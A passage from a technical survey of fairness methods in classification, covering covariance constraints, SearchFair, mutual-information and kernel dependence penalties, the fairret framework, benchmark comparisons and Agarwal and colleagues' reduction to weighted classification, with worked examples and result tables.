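The first section gave a case with zero covariance and a 40-point selection gap. A smaller example also shows what happens when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the four people in one group have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four in another have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the selection rates are 75% and 25%. Now add 2 to every score. The covariance is still zero because both averages rise by 2, but the selection rates become 75% and 100%, which takes the second group from a 50-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

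Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that the intercept does not affect the constraint, because it adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. Training therefore sets the intercept only to reduce the loss, regardless of the effect on the gap.

Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, arrive at the same constraint by another route. They start from equal selection rates at every possible threshold, replace the step function with a straight line, and find that the threshold drops out. Their remedy is to match the variance of the scores as well as the average:

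−s ≤ θᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)θ ≤ s

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two groups' features. They tested it on wine ratings, with white and red wines as the groups, and on German credit records, with renters and homeowners. The extra constraint often reduced the largest gap across all thresholds with little loss of predictive accuracy. However, it isn't convex, and their algorithm finds only a local optimum. It also wouldn't help in the example above, where the scores in both groups have a variance of 3.

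A strict limit on covariance can also err in the other direction, by excluding a classifier that satisfies demographic parity perfectly. For example, scores of 1, 1, −1, −1 in one group and 3, 3, −1, −1 in the other give equal selection rates, but the average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero. Zafar and colleagues state that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough dataset, but this conclusion needs a stronger condition than equal selection rates, such as the two groups having the same distribution of scores. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives examples of both kinds of error.

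### Flexible models

Lohaus and colleagues also tested boundaries that can curve. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the census income data with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats only nearby examples as similar. They varied the covariance limit and the strength of regularisation, which penalises complicated boundaries. When regularisation was weak, the covariance limit had almost no influence on the selection gap. Tightening the limit helped only when stronger regularisation kept the boundary simple.

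Their explanation is that a flexible classifier can change a few people's scores a great deal and leave everyone else's alone. In the example with eight people, a single score of −3 offsets three scores of 1. A few adjustments like this bring the averages together at little cost in loss, but hardly anyone crosses the threshold. A linear classifier has less room to do this, because changing a weight changes the score of everyone who has that feature. (Neural networks are more flexible still, and a later section covers how they overfit.)

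### Closer approximations

An obvious repair is to replace the straight line with something closer to the step function. A longer article by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), also called *Fairness Constraints*, extends the covariance to error rates by computing it over a relevant subset of people. Some of the resulting constraints are "convex-concave". Lohaus and colleagues analyse a version that replaces the score d with min(0, d), which measures how far rejected people fall below the threshold and gives all accepted people the same value, zero.

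Unlike the original covariance, this quantity depends on the intercept, but it makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. The constraint can also miss a large gap in selection rates. In the first version of the example, the one rejected person at −3 gives the first group an average of −0.75, and the three rejected people at −1 give the second group the same average. The constraint therefore allows selection rates of 75% and 25%.

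Zhang and colleagues keep the problem convex by using two approximations, one that is never below the real gap and one that is never above it. With hinge functions, which consist of two straight pieces, these are

upper = average of max(0, 1 + d) in group 1 + average of max(0, 1 − d) in group 0 − 1

lower = average of min(1, d) in group 1 + average of min(1, −d) in group 0 − 1

Training then keeps the upper value below one limit and the lower value above another. For the eight scores, the upper value is 2 and the lower value is −1, while the real gap is 0.5. The upper value always exceeds the lower one by at least 2, the full width of the range of possible gaps (−1 to 1). Both values can therefore lie between −ε and ε only if ε is at least 1, or 100 percentage points.

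Zhang and colleagues adjust the two limits to allow for some of this slack, but on a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could meet the adjusted limits for any symmetric ε up to 113 points. With hinge functions, similar arithmetic shows that the adjusted problem has a solution only if ε is at least as large as the biggest gap any classifier could produce from the features, a limit that every classifier already meets.

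Zhang and colleagues calculate this maximum from a rule that accepts everyone whose features make them more likely than average to belong to the favoured group. It is 96.7 points on the census income data and 51.6 on the Dutch census. If the maximum is below the analyst's limit, training needs no fairness constraint. In experiments on these two datasets, the two-sided method reached smaller gaps than either the covariance constraint or its convex-concave successor. Zhang and colleagues varied the limits to obtain different gaps, so the limits presumably worked there as settings to tune rather than as guarantees.

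### SearchFair

SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, uses an approximation only to push the classifier in the right direction, and checks the real gap after each round of training. It minimises

loss + λ · R + β · Ω

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap, Ω is a regularisation term such as the sum of squared weights, and λ and β are coefficients. R has no absolute value, so a large enough λ can reverse the gap.

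The search first trains with λ = 0 to find which group has the higher selection rate. It then picks an R that counts against that group, such as the upper hinge expression above or its mirror image, and trains again with λ = 1. If the other group now has the higher rate, some λ between 0 and 1 should make the rates equal. The search tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign, and repeats this ten times.

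The halving works if the gap changes continuously with λ, and Lohaus and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Their proof requires a bounded R and a strongly convex objective, which a squared penalty on the weights ensures. Small changes to the classifier must produce small changes in its scores, and there must be almost nobody exactly on the decision boundary. The model class and the distribution of the data must also meet mild technical conditions. The search itself needs two starting values of λ that give gaps of opposite sign. If 0 and 1 don't, the analyst has to choose a different range or a different R.

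The proof concerns the gap in the whole population, but the search has to use a sample, so the gap on new data may not be zero. The proof also doesn't ensure that the classifier is accurate. However, it doesn't require R to be a close approximation. An analyst who already has code for the covariance constraint could in principle use the signed covariance as R and add the search.

The table shows results for demographic parity on test data, averaged over ten runs. Lohaus and colleagues set the covariance limit to zero and left the sensitive attribute out of the features. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether the person is smiling from other descriptions, and the groups are men and women. The last column shows the error of predicting the same label for everyone.

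| Dataset | Kernel | Gap, no constraint | Gap, covariance | Gap, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, covariance | Error, SearchFair | Error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | linear | 25 | 0 | 0 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Census income | RBF | 21 | 20 | 1 | 18% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Dutch census | linear | 17 | 3 | 2 | 19% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Dutch census | RBF | 16 | 13 | 2 | 19% | 20% | 23% | 48% |
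| CelebA | linear | 25 | 21 | 2 | 16% | 16% | 19% | 48% |
| CelebA | RBF | 20 | 17 | 1 | 15% | 15% | 17% | 48% |
| COMPAS | linear | 20 | 3 | 3 | 34% | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| COMPAS | RBF | 20 | 12 | 7 | 32% | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| Communities and crime | linear | 65 | 15 | 1 | 16% | 27% | 33% | 34% |
| Communities and crime | RBF | 67 | 45 | 2 | 14% | 20% | 32% | 34% |

With a linear kernel, the covariance constraint brought the gap down to 3 points or less on three of the five datasets. With the RBF kernel it always left at least 12 points. (On a sixth dataset, German credit, the gap was about 5 points without any constraint and no method clearly improved on that.)

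The constraint can fail even with a linear classifier, as it did on CelebA. The difference between the groups' average scores fell from 0.51 to 0.02, almost exactly what the constraint requires, but the selection gap fell only from 25 to 21 points. SearchFair reduced the selection gap to 2 points, while the average scores still differed by 0.42.

SearchFair's small gaps are less impressive where its error is close to that of a constant prediction, as on the census income and communities data, because treating everyone almost alike easily equalises selection rates. On COMPAS with a linear kernel, the covariance constraint reached the same gap as SearchFair with a lower error. On census income data, Kamiran and Calders's decision tree came close to parity with a much smaller loss of accuracy than SearchFair, but the comparison is rough because Lohaus and colleagues left out several columns,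 including capital gains and losses.

Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation strength and kernel width that gave the highest accuracy, which tends to favour flexible models, where the covariance constraint is weakest. When they instead chose the fairest combination among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the covariance constraint matched SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. Lohaus and colleagues object that this procedure makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. An analyst who only wants a small gap may not mind, and can improve an existing system this way without changing the training code.

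### Later work on the constraint

Yao and colleagues replace the raw score in the covariance with a bounded, S-shaped function of it, which also makes the measured gap less variable. They add a training procedure that repeatedly reduces the discrepancy between the surrogate and the real gap. On three real datasets, their methods generally improved fairness and stability, with accuracy comparable to that of the alternatives. However, the optimisation problem is no longer convex. The next section covers penalties that also capture nonlinear dependence.

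Deza and colleagues keep the convexity and tighten the approximation. Their exact formulation gives each person a variable z that equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Searching over these 0-or-1 values is slow, so the usual shortcut lets z take any value between 0 and 1. Setting every z to ½ then makes the gap zero for any classifier, so the constraint has no effect. Deza and colleagues show that the covariance constraint is closely related to this shortcut, except that the analyst shrinks a constant, which should be large enough to cover every score, until the constraint has an effect.

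Their tighter version penalises fractional values of z. If z = ½, the formulation splits the person into two halves, one scored above the threshold and one below it, whose average is the person's actual score. The objective uses the average loss of the two halves. Because the loss is convex, this average is never less than the loss at the actual score, and the difference grows as that score moves away from the threshold. The problem is still convex, and a least-squares version with 2,000 people takes about five seconds to solve.

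The exact method took a few minutes on a sample of 1,000 people from CelebA, half of them used for training, and gave the best trade-off between accuracy and gap on the training data. Each convex method could reduce the gap only to a certain level, however strongly Deza and colleagues weighted fairness.

The exact method lost much of its advantage on test data. It tends to leave many people with scores very close to the threshold, where a slight difference in features can reverse a prediction. The covariance constraint and the hinge functions are less prone to this because they account for each score's distance from the threshold. Deza and colleagues get a similar benefit by asking for equal selection rates at several extra thresholds on either side of the real one. With 15 thresholds between −3 and 3, their convex method performed about as well on test data as the exact one and produced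 smaller gaps than the covariance constraint or the two-sided hinge method.

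## Penalties on the dependence between prediction and group

The covariance constraint compares only average scores and works best with linear classifiers. Other measures of dependence can serve as penalties in any model trained by gradient descent, including neural networks, and some compare much more than averages.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, penalise the mutual information between prediction and group:

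I(Ŷ; A) = Σ P(A = a, Ŷ = y) · ln [P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y)]

The sum runs over all combinations of group and prediction, and is zero only when the two are independent. For the ten applicants, with selection rates of 80% and 40%, it is 0.086. With rates of 70% and 50% it would be 0.021, so halving the gap cuts the penalty to about a quarter. Because the penalty weakens so quickly near parity, closing the last few percentage points of the gap takes a much larger coefficient.

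Kamishima and colleagues add this to logistic regression:

minimise log loss + η · n · I(Ŷ; A) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of people, η is the fairness coefficient, and the last term is ordinary regularisation. The estimate of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the average predicted probability for everyone in group a, and the estimate of P(Ŷ = 1) is the average over both groups. An earlier version used the prediction for each group's average person instead, which gave poor approximations.

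Their model has a separate set of weights w for each group, so it needs each person's group as an input at prediction time. This raises the same legal objection as group-specific thresholds. The penalty also works with a single set of weights for both groups.

The method was tested on 16,281 people from the census income data, using five-fold cross-validation. The gap in selection rates is the men's rate minus the women's.

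| Method | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 85.1% | 18.9 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 18.4 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | 81.3% | −0.2 |

At η = 30, the model is barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The last row shows an older method by Calders and Verwer, which trains a naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts them until the predicted classes show no gap between the groups. It did better than the prejudice remover at small gaps.

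Kamishima and colleagues argue that their method has a different advantage, that it learns to ignore features that depend on group. Their evidence is an artificial dataset in which the first feature is a random number e, and the second is e + 1 in one group and e − 1 in the other. With η = 150, the weights on the two features were about 55 and −53 in one group and 56 and −54 in the other. I read these weights differently, because the second feature still has a large weight. That weight almost cancels the weight on the first feature, and a separate intercept for each group removes the effect of adding or subtracting 1, so both groups end up with a score of roughly 2e − 0.5. The model has used group membership to undo the difference between the groups, which it could not do without knowing the group.

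According to Defrance and colleagues, the AIF360 version of the prejudice remover works only with logistic regression and a binary attribute. Its default coefficient of 1 will probably have little effect, since a coefficient of 5 removed only a quarter of the gap in the table. *MIFair* (2026) extends the penalty to several classes and to combinations of attributes, and estimates the mutual information from small batches of data.

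### Probabilities and decisions

The prejudice remover penalty uses averages of predicted probabilities, so it can be zero while the decisions differ widely between groups. Suppose a model gives each of ten men a 60% chance of repaying a loan, six of ten women a 90% chance, and the other four women a 15% chance. The average is 60% in both groups, so the estimated mutual information is zero. A lender who accepts everyone above 50% accepts all ten men and six of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points in acceptance rates. If the lender raises the threshold to 65%, no men and six women qualify, a gap of 60 points in favour of women.

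The penalty would be right if the lender drew each decision at random, which few lenders do. Accepting a person with a 60% chance 60% of the time would give both groups an expected selection rate of 60%.

In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) suspected that this was why the older naive Bayes method had beaten their own. They built a second prejudice remover that computes the mutual information from thresholded decisions, and compared it with the original on census income data (15,696 people) and the Dutch census (60,420 people).

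| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Logistic regression without sex | 86.2% | 17.2 | 18.5% |
| Census income | Original prejudice remover | 81.4% | 5.6 | 5.0% |
| Census income | Version using decisions | 82.8% | 0.8 | 24.1% |
| Dutch census | Logistic regression without sex | 81.9% | 17.1 | 42.2% |
| Dutch census | Original prejudice remover | 79.0% | 16.1 | 32.0% |
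| Dutch census | Version using decisions | 71.6% | 0.1 | 63.5% |

On the Dutch data, the original penalty reduced the gap by only one point. On the census income data it appears to have done much better, but the classifier selected only 5% of people. If a third of the people it classified were women, as in the full dataset, the selection rates were about 7% for men and 1% for women. The women's rate would then be 18% of the men's, down from 29% without the penalty, so the classifier would have become less fair by the 80% rule.

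The version using decisions nearly closed the gap on both datasets, but its penalty has no usable gradient. Kamishima and colleagues had to train it with a search method that doesn't need gradients, which may be one reason for its low accuracy on the Dutch data. Adjusting each group's threshold after ordinary training reached the same gap on that data with 77.8% accuracy.

A compromise is to replace the threshold with a steep curve. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses tanh(c · max(0, d)), where d is a person's signed distance from the threshold. A larger c brings the curve closer to a yes-or-no decision but makes the gradient less useful, because it is nearly zero except just above the threshold. The curve is also flat for rejected people, so the penalty does not directly push their scores up.

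### Comparing whole distributions

If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, they have equal selection rates at every threshold. Several penalties aim for this stronger condition.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares people in pairs. A kernel k gives each pair a similarity, such as exp(−(r − r′)²/2σ²) for scores r and r′, where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared MMD is

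MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 · average k between groups

If the groups have the same distribution, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, so MMD is zero. With the kernel above, an MMD of zero in the whole population also means that the distributions are identical. With the simpler kernel k = r · r′, MMD² is only the squared difference in average scores. Training estimates MMD² by replacing the three averages with averages over pairs in the current batch. For equal opportunity, the estimate uses only people with a positive label.

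An MMD penalty works with any model trained by gradient descent, and an analyst can apply it to a hidden layer of a neural network as well as to the final score. If a hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so does every score computed from it alone. MinDiff, covered in the section on neural networks, is a penalty of this type.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel for predictions and another for group membership. It tests whether people with similar predictions also tend to belong to the same group. The usual estimate from a batch of n people is

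HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where K contains the similarity of each pair's predictions, L contains the similarity of their groups, and H subtracts the averages of rows and columns. With suitable kernels, a population value of zero means that prediction and group are independent. If both kernels are simple products, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance. It fits the same models as MMD and also handles several groups or a continuous attribute such as age.

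For two groups, HSIC is closely related to MMD. If L is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, then in the population

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

where p is the share of people in one group. The same difference between groups therefore produces a much smaller HSIC when one group is rare. Compared with two equal groups, the penalty is over 600 times smaller when one group is 1% of the population, so an analyst can't carry the coefficient over from one dataset to another.

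The third measure, Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation, is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the score and the attribute in any way:

HGR(R, A) = max over functions f and g of correlation(f(R), g(A))

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation between score and group lies between 0 and 1, and zero means independence. For two groups, HGR² is the share of the variance in group membership that the score can explain. Since a yes-or-no decision is a function of the score, HGR also limits the gap in selection rates between the groups. If the groups are the same size, the gap at any threshold is at most HGR.

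HGR is difficult to estimate from a batch because, if everyone in the batch has a different score, some function f matches each score to the right group, and the estimated correlation is 1 whatever the population value. Practical methods therefore smooth the distributions first or restrict f and g to a limited class of functions, such as small neural networks. The penalty can then be used with any model that has usable gradients, but the limit on the selection gap holds only for the exact HGR. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses an HGR penalty as a baseline.

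A small value means different things for different measures. Suppose a model gives every man a 51% chance and every woman 49%. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.0004, compared with 0.79 if the chances were 100% and 0%, yet a threshold of 50% still accepts every man and no women. The exact HGR is 1, because each person's sex can be determined from the score. Only a value of exactly zero guarantees parity under MMD or HSIC, and training rarely reaches zero.

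Adversarial training learns the penalty instead of using a fixed formula. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) describes a second network that tries to predict the group from the model's output, and a term in the model's objective that penalises the model when that network succeeds.

### fairret and moving denominators

The penalties so far mostly target independence. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, provide a framework for many more criteria, with code for PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The general objective is again loss + λR, but the analyst chooses which rate R should equalise. The framework covers any rate of the form

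γ(k) = E[A_k · (α₀ + β₀h)] / E[A_k · (α₁ + β₁h)]

where h is the predicted probability, A_k is 1 for members of group k and 0 for others, and the α and β terms may depend on a person's features and label but not on the model or group. These are four examples:

| Criterion | Numerator adds up | Denominator adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | h | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | h · Y | Y |
| Predictive parity | h · Y | h |
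| Treatment equality | (1 − h) · Y | h · (1 − Y) |

Predictive parity requires that the same proportion of accepted people turn out to be suitable in each group. Treatment equality requires that the ratio of wrongly rejected to wrongly accepted people be the same in each group.

The simplest penalties in the framework start from the relative violation |γ(k)/γ̄ − 1|, where γ̄ is the rate over everyone. SmoothMax, for example, is a smooth version of the largest violation. These penalties move all scores within a group in the same direction by similar amounts. Projection penalties provide a more detailed correction. At each step, they search for the closest set of scores that would satisfy the criterion and penalise the model's distance from it. Ten steps of this inner search were enough in practice.

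In the first two rows of the table, the denominator depends only on the data, so setting a group's rate equal to a value c or to the overall rate is a linear condition on h. In the last two rows, the denominator depends on the predictions. The condition is still linear for a fixed c, since equal precision becomes E[A_k · (hY − ch)] = 0, but the overall precision used as c changes as the model trains. Buyl and colleagues recompute c during training and have no proof that this converges.

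They trained neural networks on four datasets about bank marketing, credit-card default, law-school admission and income, with ten random seeds. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the penalties reduced violations with little loss in how well the models ranked people, and projection clearly beat SmoothMax. For predictive parity and treatment equality, every method performed poorly. SmoothMax never made the violation worse, but projection usually worsened both the violation and the ranking. Overfitting explains part of the poor performance, since SmoothMax reduced violations much more consistently on training data than on test data.

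A penalty that works for selection rates may therefore not work as well for predictive parity. The framework also uses probabilities in place of decisions, and Buyl and colleagues warn that users may still apply a hard threshold to them.

### Small groups in small batches

Gradient descent usually estimates the loss from a small random batch of people. The ordinary loss is an average over individuals, so its batch estimates are correct on average. Batch estimates of the absolute gap between groups are too large on average, because random noise tends to increase them.

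A dependence penalty computed on a small batch is noisy when one group is small. If a model selects 20% of both groups in the whole population, their selection rates in a batch of 128 people, about six of them from the minority, will still differ by about 13 points on average. In a batch of 4,096, with about 205 people from the minority, the average difference is about 2 points. Penalties based on predicted probabilities have smaller errors, because probabilities vary less than yes-or-no decisions, but they are also noisier in small batches. Equal opportunity is harder to estimate because it compares only people with a positive label. If a fifth of the minority have a positive label, the batch of 128 contains about one such person.

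The noise also distorts training. The penalty may push the minority's scores up in one batch and down in the next. The model can reduce the penalty's average value by making everyone's scores more alike, which lowers accuracy without closing any real gap between the groups.

Buyl and colleagues measured this error by splitting a test set of 39,133 people into batches of different sizes. Small batches overestimated the SmoothMax penalty. With batches of about 1,024 people or more, the average penalty across batches was close to the value for the whole test set, and they used 4,096 in training to be safe. Data with a rarer group than theirs would need larger batches. For penalties that compare group averages, you can also draw a sample with the same number of people from each group and use it only to compute the penalty. Kernel penalties take a lot of computation on large batches, because a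 batch of 4,096 people produces nearly 17 million entries in each matrix of pairs.

### Tuning and local optima

A penalty coefficient has no unit, and the same value can have very different effects on different data. In their 2017 experiments, Kamishima and colleagues used η = 30 for the original prejudice remover on both datasets. This reduced the gap by over 11 points on one dataset and by one point on the other. For the version using decisions, they needed a coefficient of 10,000. When tuning the coefficient, the analyst should measure the gap in actual decisions, since the value of the penalty can be misleading.

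Most of these objectives are also non-convex, even when the model is logistic regression. Average predicted probabilities are nonlinear functions of the weights, so these objectives lose the convexity that made the covariance constraint attractive. Kamishima and colleagues found many local minima at large η, and results on their artificial data became unstable when η exceeded 200. On the two census datasets, the original method put everyone in one class once η exceeded 100. Buyl and colleagues leave the penalty out for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data so the model can learn something before the penalty restricts it.

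### Which penalty works best?

Published comparisons are hard to combine because researchers prepare the same data differently. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that reported accuracies on the census income data differed by up to 17 points between papers. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark uses the same data preparation and code for every method. It covers 14 tabular and image datasets, plus a test on text, and the full study took 45,079 training runs. All tasks have two classes and two groups.

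The main comparison used 27,568 of these runs and included a penalty on the difference in average predictions, the prejudice remover, HSIC and two adversarial methods. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, especially on tabular data, but did relatively worse on images. Raising the coefficient generally reduced the gap, except with adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered and hard to control. On tabular data and images, fairness varied much more than accuracy during training, so stopping at an arbitrary point can give misleading results.

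Some popular datasets are poor tests of any penalty. Han and colleagues measured the selection gap between men and women across ten runs without a penalty. On the census income dataset, the gap averaged 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the German credit dataset, it averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could seem to remove much of the gap by luck.

Buyl and colleagues compared the benchmark's versions of HSIC, the prejudice remover and adversarial training with their own penalties. Their projection penalty, rather than HSIC, gave the best trade-off between predictive performance and demographic parity, even with a single sensitive attribute.

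Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared penalties based on average predictions, mutual information, MMD and HSIC with a new one. They used four tabular datasets and one image dataset. The new penalty takes the same three averages as MMD but combines their logarithms:

D = ln(average k within group 0) + ln(average k within group 1) − 2 · ln(average k between groups)

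Liu and colleagues report that the new penalty consistently improved demographic parity and equal opportunity while keeping accuracy competitive, and that its results were less sensitive to the coefficient. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that, for normal distributions, D is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and present this as a tighter bound. This guarantees a small D when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small, but not the reverse, so the case for the new penalty rests on the experiments.

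*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adapted the benchmark's code for tests on four tabular datasets. Newer benchmarks go beyond the original benchmark's two classes and two groups. For example, *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) tests numerical predictions with continuous attributes on 21 datasets. A later section covers this setting.

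## The reduction to weighted classification

Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly train an ordinary learner on weighted examples, rather than adding a penalty to its objective. After each round, their method measures the fairness violation in the predictions and adjusts the weights, stopping when the violation is close to a chosen limit. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it solves a hard problem by repeatedly solving a more familiar one.

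### Fairness as linear inequalities

The method covers definitions of fairness that consist of linear inequalities between conditional averages. For demographic parity, let μ_a be the selection rate in group a and μ the rate over everyone. The constraints are

μ_a − μ ≤ ε and μ − μ_a ≤ ε, for every group a

Two groups therefore give four inequalities. Equalized odds needs the same pair for every combination of group and label, which makes eight.

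The limit ε applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, which is smaller than the gap between the groups. For example, in the employer's decisions on the ten applicants, each group is 20 points from the overall rate, while the gap is 40. A limit of 2 points allows a gap of 4 if the two groups are the same size, but little more than 2 if one group is very small.

The method looks for a randomised classifier, Q, which chooses among ordinary classifiers at random. This averages their selection rates exactly. If one classifier selects 80% of men and another selects 40%, tossing a coin between them selects 60% on average. Error averages in the same way, so both error and constraint violations are linear in the probabilities that Q gives to the ordinary classifiers, even when those classifiers are decision trees. Averaging the parameters of two classifiers can instead produce a large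 gap in selection rates between groups, even if neither classifier has one, as the section on the covariance constraint showed.

### The game

With a Lagrange multiplier λ_k for each inequality, the problem becomes

min over Q, max over λ: err(Q) + Σ_k λ_k · (v_k(Q) − ε)

where err is the share of wrong predictions and v_k is the left-hand side of inequality k. Each λ_k is at least 0, and their sum is at most B.

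Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which a learner chooses Q and pays the amount above to an opponent who chooses the multipliers. At the equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The learner's Q is then the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the limits, apart from a small violation that the cap B may leave. The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds:

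1. The opponent sets λ_k = B · e^(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j e^(θ_j)), where every θ_k starts at 0.
2. The learner trains the single classifier that is best for these multipliers.
3. The opponent adds η · (v_k − ε) to each θ_k, where v_k comes from the new classifier and η is a learning rate.

The exponentiated-gradient update raises the multipliers on violated inequalities and lowers the others. The final classifier is the average over all rounds, meaning that it picks one round's classifier at random, each with equal probability. The averages converge even if individual rounds keep oscillating.

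The algorithm stops when neither the learner nor the opponent could gain more than a tolerance ν by departing from its average choice. The opponent's best alternative is to put all of B on the most violated inequality, or to set every multiplier to zero if none is violated. Finding the learner's best alternative takes a second training run, using the average multipliers.

### The ten applicants

An ordinary learner can carry out step 2 because the multipliers amount to a surcharge for accepting someone from group a:

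δ_a = λ_a / p_a − Σ_b λ_b

Here p_a is the group's share of the data, and λ_a is the multiplier for selecting too many of the group minus the multiplier for selecting too few. A negative surcharge reduces the loss. Disagreeing with a person's label adds a loss of 1, as usual. The person's new training label is whichever decision has the lower total loss, and the weight is the difference between the two totals.

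In the first round all multipliers are equal, so the surcharges are zero and the learner trains on the original data. Suppose it can learn any rule based on the features other than sex. It then reproduces the employer's decisions, and the acceptance rate is 20 points above the overall rate for men and 20 points below it for women. With B = 10, ε = 0 and η = 1/16, the second round has a surcharge of 0.1 for accepting a man and a rebate of 0.1 for accepting a woman. The table shows the resulting labels and weights, and those for a surcharge and rebate of 1.2.

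| Applicants | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting, at 0.1 | New label and weight | Cost of accepting, at 1.2 | New label and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 accepted men | 1 | 0.1 | positive, 0.9 | 1.2 | negative, 0.2 |
| 1 rejected man | 0 | 1.1 | negative, 1.1 | 2.2 | negative, 2.2 |
| 2 accepted women | 1 | −0.1 | positive, 1.1 | −1.2 | positive, 2.2 |
| 3 rejected women | 0 | 0.9 | negative, 0.9 | −0.2 | positive, 0.2 |

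A surcharge of 0.1 leaves the labels unchanged, so this flexible learner still copies the employer's decisions. As the section on reweighing showed, a rule that fits every label has the lowest weighted error under any positive weights. But the surcharge keeps growing, and once it exceeds 1 it changes labels, as massaging does. With the settings above, this happens in the twelfth round. The learner then accepts all five women and rejects applicants 2, 4 and 5. It still accepts applicants 1 and 3, both men, because they have the same features as applicant 10, a woman with a much larger weight.

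The new rule has a gap of 60 points in favour of women, so the surcharge falls and the learner goes back to copying the employer. From then on, it picks the new rule in two rounds out of every five. The average therefore approaches a mixture with 60% weight on the employer's rule and 40% on the new one. This mixture selects 64% of each group and agrees with the employer's decisions 80% of the time, which is the highest accuracy a rule with no gap can reach on these data.

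The average converges slowly because it includes the first eleven rounds. The gap is still 8 points after 50 rounds and 0.8 points after 500. Fairlearn speeds this up by adding a step after each round that finds the best probabilities for the classifiers trained so far. Here it would find the 60/40 mixture in the twelfth round.

### Grid search and the link to reweighing

With two groups, the adjustments δ_a and δ_b for demographic parity satisfy p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0, so one number determines both. Agarwal and colleagues' second method, grid search, trains one classifier for each of a range of values of this number, and the analyst chooses among them. The chosen classifier is deterministic.

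For equalized odds the surcharge can also depend on the label, and the condition holds for each label separately, so the grid has two dimensions. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing is one point on it. As long as the surcharge δ is between −1 and 1, a positive example has weight 1 − δ and a negative one has weight 1 + δ. These surcharges reproduce the reweighing weights for the ten applicants:

| Applicants | Surcharge | Weight |
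|---|---|---|
| 4 accepted men | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 accepted women | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 rejected man | 1 | 2 |
| 3 rejected women | −0.33 | 0.67 |

They meet the condition for each label, since 4 × 0.25 = 2 × 0.5 and 1 × 1 = 3 × 0.33. The grid for demographic parity doesn't contain this point, because every point in that grid has the same added penalty for accepted and rejected men. Reweighing was designed for demographic parity, but its weights are among those searched for equalized odds.

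Grid search can miss good solutions. For the flexible learner above, it finds only the employer's rule and the rule that favours women, unless the grid includes a surcharge of exactly 1, where several rules tie. Yet a deterministic rule that rejects applicant 4, accepts applicant 7 and otherwise copies the employer has no gap and 80% accuracy.

The grid also grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, so trying ten values in each dimension means training 1,000 or 1,000,000 classifiers respectively. Agarwal and colleagues consider this prohibitive. Defrance and colleagues found no clear statement in the online documentation of either AIF360 or Fairlearn about which kinds of sensitive attribute the reductions can handle.

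### The guarantees and the number of rounds

On the training data, the returned classifier's error is at most 2ν higher than that of the best randomised classifier that meets the limits, and each violation is at most ε + (1 + 2ν)/B.

On new data, sampling adds a term to each bound. For the error, this term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For group a's violation of demographic parity, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n_a, where n_a is the size of the group, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for one of 10,000. For equalized odds, the relevant size is the number of people in the group with a given label. These terms also grow with the flexibility of the model class, which matters for the neural networks in a later section.

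The number of rounds needed for demographic parity is at most

16 · B² · ln(2|A| + 1) / ν²

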